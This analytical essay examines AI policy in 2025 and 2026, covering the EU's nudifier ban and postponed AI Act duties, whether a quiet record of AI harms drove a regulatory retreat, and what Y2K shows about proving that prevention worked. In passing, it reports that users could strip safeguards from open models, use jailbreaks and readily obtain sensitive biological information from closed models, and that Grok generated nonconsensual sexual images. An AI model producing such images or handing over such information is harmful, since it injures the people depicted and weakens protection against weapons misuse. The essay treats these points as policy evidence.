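The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the Grok scandal, the European Commission proposed to simplify the Act, mainly by postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

Grok led the European Parliament to include a ban on AI "nudifier" systems in the position it adopted in March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, as reported in the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those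 for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The nudifier ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

Of Parliament's two lead negotiators, one stressed the postponement and the other the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes the conservative Arba Kokalari as saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", and reports that the liberal Michael McNamara was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act but still welcomed the ban. The ban probably made the package harder to vote against. But the postponement had come first, so nobody needed Grok to justify it. The stated reasons for postponing were late technical standards, unfinished national authorities and the cost to companies.

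The ban applies to a company that puts an AI system on the market in either of these situations:

- The system is meant to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

Using a system for that purpose is also illegal. The second situation is the important one for a general chatbot like Grok, and it applies even if nobody has been hurt. So a scandal about real victims led to a rule about what a system can do.

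For adults, the ban covers only realistic images that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity. It leaves out pictures of people who are partly undressed, so many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry would still be legal. Safeguards also need to withstand only tricks that don't require "significant technical modification". Someone who downloads an open image model and fine-tunes it on photographs of a neighbour breaks the law, but the developer probably does not, even though Kapoor and colleagues had identified this as the case where open models clearly added risk.

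AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a brief from a German campaign group, had supported the ban on condition that lawmakers defined consent precisely and made clear who was liable. The final text defines consent closely. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites had had since July to prepare. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

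Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new rules. She argues that the EU's existing law on large platforms, which makes them assess and reduce risks to society, should have helped prevent the scandal. If she is right, politicians passed the ban partly to show concern about a harm they already had the power to act on.

### Did attention move, or did both rise?

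The postponed European duties mostly concern present dangers, so governments did not simply turn from distant dangers to present ones. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, where people can already lose a job or a loan because of a bad system. The AI Act's separate duties for the largest general-purpose models, which include assessing severe risks, had applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them.

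Britain made a similar change on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, although people often cite the renaming as a retreat from catastrophic risk. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. It did drop a present harm. Kraus quotes it as saying it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", after a pledge in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

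| When | Where | Harms already visible | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | US federal government | Sexual deepfakes outlawed; Biden's order, with its measures on discrimination and privacy, revoked | Reporting duty for powerful models revoked |
| February 2025 | United Kingdom | Criminal misuse added to the institute's work, bias dropped | Weapons and cyberattacks kept |
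| June 2025 | G7 | Deepfake fraud missing from the statement | Biological threats missing too |
| September to October 2025 | California | Companion-chatbot law signed | Transparency law for frontier developers signed |
| July 2026 | European Union | Nudification banned; duties on hiring, credit and policing systems postponed | Duties on the largest models left in place |

Only the American federal government comes close to having replaced concern about catastrophe with concern about everyday harm, and even there, revoking Biden's order removed some protections against everyday harm. In California both concerns rose within two weeks, and at the G7 both fell. The Take It Down Act was also introduced in mid-2024, when concern about catastrophe was still high, so the two concerns had been growing together.

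These five cases are a selection, so they can't show the overall balance of policy. Counting bills would have its own problem, because a bill about break reminders would count as much as one about testing for pathogens. But the cases don't fit well with the idea that attention passed from future harms to present ones. A few present issues, above all sexual images and children's safety, gained attention almost everywhere, while others, such as bias and unfair decisions, often lost it alongside AI safety.

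### The argument over which harms should come first

In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* called the move away from existential risk "all to the good" for the time being. It argued that more urgent harms should come first because researchers and officials have limited time and AI that could threaten humanity seemed remote. It accepted that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human-level ability.

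That makes the case depend on timing, and later progress has weakened it. The commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary technician, and cited a survey of 475 researchers in which 76% doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. The Olympiad gold medals came within days, and by mid-2026 the best models had become far better at hacking. Someone who accepted the Brookings argument in 2025 should, by the same reasoning, have been spending more time on severe risks by late 2026.

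The opposing view is that visible harm is a poor guide to the largest risks. Suppose one harm hurts 50,000 people every year, and another has a one-in-200 chance each year of killing 20 million. The second would kill an average of 100,000 people a year, but there is about a 95% chance that it would not happen in a given decade. A government that responded only to harms that had already occurred would probably spend nothing on preventing it. Kraus adds that cooperation takes time to build, so leaders who wait may have to act under pressure and without the trust they need.

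The weak point of this argument is the one-in-200 probability. Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more, while the images Grok produced can be counted. Multiplying a guessed probability by the size of a possible harm doesn't give a politician enough reason to neglect a known victim.

Some safeguards serve both purposes, and some people avoid the choice by saying that most do. The European ban's examples of adequate measures include cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, filtering what they produce and detecting abuse, and developers use the same methods against requests about weapons. A company that learned to test image tools properly before release would probably be better at testing for other dangers. However, much of what legislators passed works only after the harm has occurred or against only one harm. A 48-hour removal rule helps someone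 whose picture is on a website, but it would do nothing about a model that had already explained how to make a pathogen.

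## Whether the quiet record caused the retreat

Policy urgency fell in 2025, after two years without a visible AI disaster. The lack of disasters may have made officials less worried. But over the same period Donald Trump won the presidential election, AI companies fought proposed rules, and politicians talked more about competition with China. To attribute the decline to the quiet record, we would need a plausible explanation of how an uneventful year could change an official's mind, and some sign that it changed the minds of officials who influenced policy.

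### False alarms

The simplest account resembles the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, applied the fable to AI in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a month after Trump's election. Leicht wrote that organisations worried about AI usually hedged when they spoke to officials, but that the hedges were lost in hurried meetings and press coverage, leaving the dire scenarios. When those scenarios failed to appear, officials might stop believing later warnings that had better evidence.

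Researchers have looked for this effect in US tornado warnings, because about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries.

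Casualty figures don't show what people were thinking. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events, within about a month of each. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken precautions. But a county's actual false alarm record did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, so they may have acted on a vague sense that little happens after a warning. The response rate was only 11%, which the researchers attributed to calling each number at most four times.

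Their respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm is. To 41% it meant a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% took it to mean a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group said forecasters had lied. AI warnings divide people in the same way, with some taking them as honest caution and others, like Trump in 2026, as a hoax.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found almost the reverse in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. About 88% of warnings in the respondents' counties had been false alarms, but respondents guessed 39%. Neither the real share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action. Respondents who guessed a higher share were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and the odds rose by about 1% with each extra percentage point in their guess. Perhaps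 people who take warnings seriously also notice more of the false ones.

Evidence from hurricanes is similar. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon's *Close encounters* recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found this false alarm played only a minor part in those residents' decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

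Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms had a large effect and Lim and colleagues found none, but the tornado studies all concern places where people hear warnings year after year. Officials had heard only a handful of warnings about AI, most of them without a date, so they could hardly have grown numb the way people in a county with a hundred false sirens might.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It might affect officials more than a false alarm does, since a single vivid escape can be enough to influence them.

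Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) ran two experiments in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In one, participants who learned about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both members of the public and people with a specialist interest in risk and disasters, and Newswise reports that some of them chose no insurance at all. In the other, participants decided whether to evacuate, and a past near miss made them less willing to leave even when the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage.

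Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tested how near misses affect the precautions people take. One group heard about a harmless near miss, another about a near miss with obvious bad consequences, and a third heard about neither. The group that heard about the harmless near miss took the fewest precautions. Its members were more optimistic than the others, but no fonder of risk.

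Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became more careless when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. According to Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, the "almost happened" view only returns people to the level of caution they would have had anyway.

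These studies mostly used imaginary choices. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied a real threat. They surveyed 871 Floridians over five days in 2019 as Dorian, a Category 5 storm, approached, and 255 of them again some months after it had missed the state. Worry about flooding had fallen. But people would worry less anyway with no hurricane offshore, and without a survey from before the storm threatened Florida, we can't tell whether worry fell below its usual level.

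This research applies best to the election deepfakes of 2023 and 2024. A legislator could see the Slovak audio clip as a fake that failed to decide an election, or as one that came within a few points of deciding it. The research applies poorly to biological attacks, because nobody knows whether a terrorist with a chatbot came close to succeeding in 2024 or whether none tried, so legislators have no known near miss to interpret.

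People who relax after a quiet year aren't necessarily mistaken. Sandman points out that safety professionals treat near misses as warnings because they already know roughly how often a dangerous practice ends in an accident. Someone who doesn't know that rate can reasonably conclude from uneventful cases that it is low.

### Losing interest without new evidence

Attention to a risk can also fade when people have learned nothing new about it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, purchases of new flood insurance policies in the United States rose by 53% in a year. By 2008 they were back at their old level, although the danger of flooding had not changed.

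The economist Anthony Downs described a general version of this in 1972 and called it the issue-attention cycle. He had environmental policy in mind, and he described five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts worry about it, but the public doesn't.
2. Some event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
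4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, and the institutions founded in the second stage carry on.

AI safety went through something like the cycle Downs described. ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 caused alarm, and governments responded confidently at the Bletchley summit. The drawbacks of regulation became clear during the fight over California's SB 1047. Leicht observed that rules about future dangers impose paperwork immediately but don't noticeably improve anyone's life in the near term. Downs placed this kind of discovery in his third stage. The British and American institutes continued through the decline under new names.

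If Downs is right, urgency would have fallen even if AI had kept causing some harm, whereas if false alarms were responsible, it should have fallen only for dangers that failed to appear. The evidence fits neither prediction well. Bias and unfair automated decisions were already hurting people, yet they lost attention in Washington and London, which counts against the false-alarm account. Sexual deepfakes gained attention well after the excitement of 2023, so people had not simply grown bored with AI. The public does not seem to have lost interest either. In a June 2026 Johns Hopkins survey, a clear majority of respondents wanted AI regulation.

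### Scepticism that came first

Several important policymakers were sceptical before the predicted harms had failed to arrive, which counts against the quiet record as the cause. In about September 2023, Ted Cruz was comparing fears of AI to old panics about typewriters. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for general-purpose models that autumn. In July 2024, four months before the election that deepfakes were predicted to disrupt, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

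When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the only well-known warnings that had clearly reached their date were those about the 2024 elections. Matt Clifford's two-year forecast had five months left, and Dario Amodei's forecast of two to three years had at least six. An official could still have relaxed by then after treating undated warnings as if they were due, but no dated forecast about biology or hacking had failed.

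Not everyone was an early sceptic, though, and for urgency to fall, the people who had been worried must have changed their minds or lost power. In Washington they mostly lost power, because the officials who wrote Biden's order left with him. Britain also changed its government, in July 2024, but Leicht reported that December, after more than a year of quiet, that Labour seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' safety commitments.

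### Reasons on paper

Decision documents seldom cite the absence of harm. Trump justified his January 2025 orders by pointing to barriers to innovation. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress the order was meant to spare start-ups from complying with many different state rules. Kratsios also defended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risk, calling such material "political rhetoric". He is not reported to have mentioned that the deepfake crisis predicted for 2024 never came.

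A bipartisan House task force came closest to making an official appeal to the quiet record. Its December 2024 report, quoted by Techdirt, advised Congress not to burden developers unduly "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". It also found limited evidence for restricting open models. Both statements concern a lack of evidence and do not mention failed forecasts.

In Leicht's main example, advocates had used AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid, and some decision-makers came to see it as more urgent than the facts supported. They trusted the advocates less after uplift trials suggested that current models gave little extra help. The trials measured capability, so on this account, too, the lack of attacks is not needed to explain the advocates' loss of credibility. Leicht named none of these decision-makers, which makes the claim hard to check.

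Documents are weak evidence about motives, and officials who stop worrying about a risk don't have to explain why. The lack of victims may have mattered most by keeping AI harms out of the documents.

### The same record, different laws

Every government saw much the same lack of catastrophic harm from AI, so if that were enough to end concern, concern should have ended everywhere.

In September 2025 Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No publicly known AI incident had come near that scale. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, the month Clifford's two years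 ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models are a weaker case, because negotiators had settled them by the end of 2023 and a law can survive through inertia. But when the EU amended its AI Act in 2026 to postpone other duties, it left these unchanged.

These cases show that a quiet record is not enough to produce a retreat. It may still have lowered policymakers' ambitions, since Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, and Hochul negotiated the RAISE Act closer to California's law before signing it. Industry opposition explains those changes at least as well. Leicht noted that start-ups and open-source academics kept fighting SB 1047 after its sponsors had made large concessions, and he expected them to organise faster the next time.

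Party politics does not explain the whole difference either. Republicans as well as Democrats in Congress blocked earlier attempts to override state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House research subcommittee, wanted federal law to take precedence in some areas but said there should also be "a state lane".

### When the harms grew

If officials relaxed because nothing had happened, they should have become more worried in 2026, when AI-assisted hacking grew much worse. The evidence is unclear, partly because the most serious attacks came late in the year and models improved sharply at the same time.

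Some concern returned before the harm arrived. Trump signed his order on voluntary early access in June, after Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill and before the autumn's attacks. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft national AI law the same month. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing models, probably suspending much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it would have left alone state laws on how people use AI.

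In July the Democrat Ted Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI" because its capabilities had advanced faster than he thought possible. According to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), he also could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term. He either overlooked the Take It Down Act or did not count it because its duties fall on platforms.

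Trump himself moved the other way in public. In January 2025 he objected to Biden's policy, saying it held back innovation, and by September 2026 he was calling the danger a hoax. His conclusion stayed the same when his reason changed, which suggests that it didn't depend on either reason.

### Cause, permission or excuse

The quiet record could have been a *cause* of officials' lower concern, *permission* to act on views they already held, or an *excuse*. Suppose that in mid-2024 terrorists had killed several hundred people with a pathogen they made with a chatbot's help. If the quiet record was a cause of an official's lower concern, that official would have stayed worried. If it only gave permission, the official would still have disliked the rules but would have found it too politically risky to scrap them so soon after the attack. If it was an excuse, the official would have scrapped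 the rules anyway and argued for it differently.

| Who | Part the quiet record probably played | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, revoking Biden's order | Permission | His party had already promised it, and there were no victims to make it costly | Moderate |
| Ted Cruz | Excuse | He was sceptical before any deadline had passed | Fairly high |
| David Sacks | Excuse | He cited a failed forecast seven months after the policy had changed | Moderate |
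| House task force | Cause, in part | Members of both parties asked for demonstrable risk | Low |
| Newsom, 2024 and 2025 | None that is visible | He vetoed one bill and signed another under the same record | Fairly high |
| EU, delaying its high-risk duties | None | Those duties mostly concern harms already happening | High |

The quiet record is best described as permitting the retreat in Washington, where it was sharpest. The election brought in officials who wanted to drop Biden's order, and competition with China gave them an argument for doing so. But they would probably not have cancelled safety reports on dangerous models six months after an AI-enabled massacre, so the quiet record probably did matter. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because no one can test it.

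The quiet record is most likely to have caused the retreat among people who began 2023 undecided about regulation, such as some backbench legislators and civil servants. Their views rarely appear in speeches and orders. Interviewing the task force's members about what they believed in mid-2023 and in late 2024 would test this better than any document they signed.

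## Whether prevention explains the quiet, and the lesson of Y2K

Politicians may have felt free to drop AI rules because the predicted harms had not arrived, but they could have misread that record. Some experts thought the harms did not occur partly because people had acted on the warnings. If so, the absence of harm was a reason to keep the precautions. But anyone can make this argument about any disaster that did not happen. People have argued for more than 25 years about one such disaster, the computer failures predicted for 1 January 2000.

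### Two ideas with one name

People often call this problem the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose meant something else by the term in 1981. He was writing about diseases in which most cases occur among the many people at low or moderate risk, because few people are at high risk. If 100,000 people each have a 1% chance of a disease and all take a pill that cuts that chance by a fifth, 200 of them avoid the disease, but each person has only a one-in-500 chance of benefiting. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes such a policy as "brilliant for the population, but of only marginal utility for any individual".

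In its popular meaning, the prevention paradox is that successful prevention removes the evidence that anyone needed it. Some writers call this the "preparedness paradox". *The paradox of prevention*, published by Sydney University Press, says that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens" and illustrates this with an imagined television series whose viewers tune in to learn whether Betty's blood pressure is still down.

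The argument over AI is about the popular meaning, where perhaps nobody knows whether the precaution worked. In Rose's case, doctors can know from trials that the pill works, and the puzzle is why any one person should bother to take it.

### The millennium bug

From the 1960s, programmers saved scarce computer storage by writing years with two digits. A program that took 00 to mean 1900 would make errors when comparing dates before 2000 with later ones. To calculate the age in 2000 of someone born in 1960, it might subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes how Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because records gave her birth year as 88.

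The problem became known as the millennium bug or Y2K, short for "year 2000". People were used to computer errors, but this one could strike a great many systems at once. They also worried that the chips built into lifts, power stations and factory machinery would fail, since these are hard to inspect and often impossible to repair.

Ross Anderson, who taught software engineering at the University of Cambridge, told colleagues in July 1998 that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain from Y2K and a 15% chance of lesser but significant trouble. He gave 60% to damage arriving indirectly through business failures abroad, and 20% to no measurable harm to the economy. He thought the most alarming outcome would probably not happen, as AI forecasters did with most of the disasters they described.

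Engineers listed all their systems, tested them, and repaired or replaced the faulty ones. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion, including around $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $200 billion for private companies alone to $500 billion in total, and none is well supported.

### What engineers found, and what failed anyway

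Thomas had led international Y2K work at the accountancy firm Deloitte and audited the preparations of Britain's air traffic controllers, so he had a stake in showing that the work was worthwhile. But many of his examples are specific. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear operator tested its reactor's computers by moving their clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. The Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

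Other tests found few faults. The food company Kraft checked 832 controllers in its factories. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. In early 1999 experts had expected 2–3% of built-in chips to fail, but tests late that year suggested a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

Hundreds of failures did occur after midnight, most of them small. Bus ticket machines jammed in Australia, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred-year rental. Thomas describes a more serious failure in Britain, in a computer system that nine hospitals used to screen for Down's syndrome. From January 2000 the system got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told they needed no further tests. Nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed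 how many babies were being born with the condition.

Some of the repairs caused failures. A mistaken fix stopped the Pentagon from processing any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days afterward it received very little data from five satellites.

### Countries that did little

The main evidence against the repairs came from places that had made few of them. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argued that Australia had wasted most of the estimated A$12 billion it spent on Y2K. He had said so publicly in 1999, so he too was defending an earlier position. His main example was Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. The head of that body thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners for Y2K work thought it had done even those badly.

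People expected Italy to suffer for its poor preparation for Y2K. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to raise awareness of the problem, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The United States and Australia planned to bring most of their embassy staff home from some unprepared countries. But Italy had about as little trouble as Britain, and small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare also reopened with few problems.

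The calm in countries without repairs matters more than the calm in Britain or the United States. If repairs were preventing a disaster, countries without them should have had one, and officials had acted on that prediction before 1 January 2000. The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". Supporters of the repairs had to explain it afterwards, and their explanations vary in quality.

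**Late starters paid less for the same protection.** Repairing a line of business software cost $1–2 in 1996, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, automatic tools cut the price to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the UN and the World Bank had set up to coordinate the work. A country that started late could therefore spend little and still fix a lot. This is the best of the explanations, though it also suggests some early starters should have waited.

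**Others protected them.** Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and helped their suppliers. Motorola paid overtime, as part of its $225 million programme, to keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over the new year, as *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports. In countries that ran out of time, operators switched to manual controls or put extra staff on duty.

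Very poor countries may have used fewer computers, but Quiggin called that explanation absurd for a country like Italy. If anything, places that relied on old mainframes should have had the most trouble.

Hidden failures cannot explain why countries that prepared thoroughly for Y2K looked like those that did not, because both groups left failures unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, as saying that people abroad were "simply embarrassed" and kept quiet. But the 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, despite reliable news stories about them, included Britain, Canada and Australia, which had prepared thoroughly.

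The spending figures also blur the contrast. The Cooperation Center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for how many computer systems it had. Thomas gives the results for three countries:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
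| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

On this measure Italy spent half as much as the United States. The figures leave out earlier years, when the United States had already spent tens of billions, so the real gap was probably wider. The Center concluded from its index that countries differed much less than they seemed to. Yet the index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. If all the money was necessary, it is hard to explain why a 159-fold difference in spending led to no visible difference in results.

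The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepted that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems. In *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, he agreed with programmers that fixing essential systems that depended on correct dates had been worthwhile. He objected to the work on everything else, including checks on whether microwave ovens were "compliant". For most systems he favoured "fix on failure", which means waiting to see what breaks and then repairing it. Anderson told the BBC that without preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", but that most of the damage would have been small and easy to repair (*How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*).

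Repairs to banks' systems, hospital equipment and the like probably prevented real Y2K failures, while much of the remaining money was probably poorly spent. Nobody can say how much, because neither Australia nor the United States compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long.

### What a claim of prevention needs

The dispute over Y2K progressed as far as it did because some people had not repaired their systems. In *The Millennium Bug*, finished three weeks before the new year, Anderson (1999) noted that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while similar firms in Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Both groups used much the same equipment, so "they could not both be right".

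He also compared his local water company, which was spending about £30 million on the bug, with a similar company in the north of England that was spending about a hundredth of that. This is a better comparison than Britain and Italy, because two British water companies differ in fewer other ways.

To show that a precaution worked, then, someone needs:

- a similar place or system that went without it;
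- evidence that the protection really differed, and did not spill over from one to the other as Motorola's help did;
- the same count of failures on both sides, including the ones that happen anyway.

Y2K researchers mostly lacked data on how often computer systems normally fail. Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineer at University College London, complained to the BBC that nobody had studied this, so nobody knew whether January 2000 was unusual.

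A second way to check is to test the unprotected system in safe conditions, as the Swedish operator did by moving its clocks forward. Anderson's survey came close to this. Cambridge University had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and flew aircraft. Anderson reviewed the faults they had found and concluded that none would have seriously disrupted the university's work even if everyone had ignored them until January.

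### Did preparation avert an election crisis?

After the 2024 American election, the R Street Institute argued that preparation for deepfakes had worked. For months, news outlets had published tens of thousands of articles about deepfakes, police forces and celebrities had recorded public warnings, and election officials had worked to become trusted sources. In February 2024, technology companies agreed to take extra steps against harmful AI, including raising public awareness. R Street concluded that these efforts together "largely eliminated the element of surprise" that a well-timed deepfake depends on.

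The warnings could plausibly have helped, because voters who expect fakes should be harder to shock. But R Street did not compare the election with any that had less preparation, and it gave two other reasons for the calm. One was that the fakes were still detectable, especially those of famous people such as Kamala Harris and Taylor Swift. The other was that Donald Trump's clear win left little reason to spread fakes about the vote count. If either reason was enough, the warnings may have made no difference. The clear win was also luck, so the 2024 election is weak evidence of what deepfakes might do during a disputed count.

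Elections held with less preparation offer a rough comparison. Slovakia voted in September 2023, five months before the companies' agreement, and its voters had presumably heard far fewer warnings than Americans had by November 2024. Yet the fake recording there seems to have moved the vote by only about one percentage point, if at all. The New Hampshire robocall also came before the agreement, and nobody has shown that it changed turnout. These cases suggest that less-prepared voters were not easy to swing either, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that persuading people is the hard part. However, a one-point shift can decide a close American state, so preparation might have mattered without averting anything like a crisis.

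A better test would compare fakes in the 20 U.S. states that had passed new limits on deceptive AI in campaigns with fakes in the other states. Fakes of presidential candidates cross state lines, so the comparison would work best for local races. The companies' agreement is harder to assess because it was a promise. Anyone who credits it would have to find out what each company did next, and whether fakes did less damage on its service than on those of companies that had not signed.

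R Street used its explanation to recommend that states reconsider whether their new restrictions were necessary. The recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the laws and the warnings came in the same months and R Street did not separate their effects.

### Safeguards and biological attacks

Prevention is a less convincing explanation for the quiet in biology, because open models, whose safeguards users can remove, were available throughout those years. Even with closed models, about 90% of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues said they had little trouble getting sensitive information.

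Company safeguards can therefore only have stopped people who would have succeeded with the best closed model but failed with everything else, including open models and jailbreaks. Probably few novices before late 2025 fit that description. The closest equivalent in this field to the Y2K test of moving a reactor's clock forward is a study in which Active Site gave novices the best models of the time with the safety classifiers switched off. These novices did no better at the main laboratory tasks than people with only the internet, which suggests that the safeguards had prevented little.

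The case for safeguards is stronger for trained scientists, and it becomes stronger as models improve. In 2026 Anthropic banned scientists in five cases that could have supported biological weapons. These cases resemble the faults that engineers found before 2000, and "So what?" is the right follow-up question for both. The Cooperation Center regretted that people too often failed to ask it when they heard that a system was not ready for Y2K, since a "failure" might mean only a wrong date on a printout. In Anthropic's cases, nobody outside the company knows whether the scientists meant to make weapons or whether they carried on with another model after the ban.

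Biological attacks are so rare that counting them will not settle whether prevention has worked. Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025, and no publicly known AI-assisted attack followed in nearly two years. That hardly proves the duty was useless, because an attack was unlikely in those years anyway and the companies kept their own safeguards.

Testing a model with its safeguards on and off would tell people more, as long as they also tested the best open model available that day. If the open model helped as much as the closed model without safeguards, the safeguards would be protecting nobody. If it helped much less, the difference would show what the safeguards could prevent until open models caught up, which by 2026 often took a matter of months.

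### Why both readings of the silence fail

Finkelstein compared the people who took credit for Y2K to someone selling tiger repellent in Golders Green, a London suburb. The seller takes the fact that no customer has ever met a tiger as proof that the repellent works, but this would be just as true if the bottle held water. A company has the same problem if it credits its safeguards for the absence of AI-made pathogens without a comparison to what happens when those safeguards are missing.

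Incentives make claims that prevention worked more common than they should be. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who recommended waiting in 1999 would gain little by being right and would take the blame if anything broke. One who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing broke, the checks could always get the credit. This may be why Y2K precautions won support from people who usually resisted precaution. *A precautionary tale*, by the Australian researchers Phillimore and Davison, observed that corporations and governments acted on Y2K before they had scientific certainty, though they routinely opposed doing so for environmental dangers such as global warming.

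The opposite argument, that nothing happened and so there was no danger, fails for the same reason, since successful prevention would also leave no harm to observe. The Swedish reactor would have shut down without preventive work, even though the new year was calm. Thomas objected that people now use Y2K to dismiss expert warnings in general, including those about climate change. Lind (2026) similarly encouraged readers to dismiss AI warnings with the title *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, although he mainly argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with AI. Covid is an odd example of a false alarm, since it killed millions of people even with precautions.

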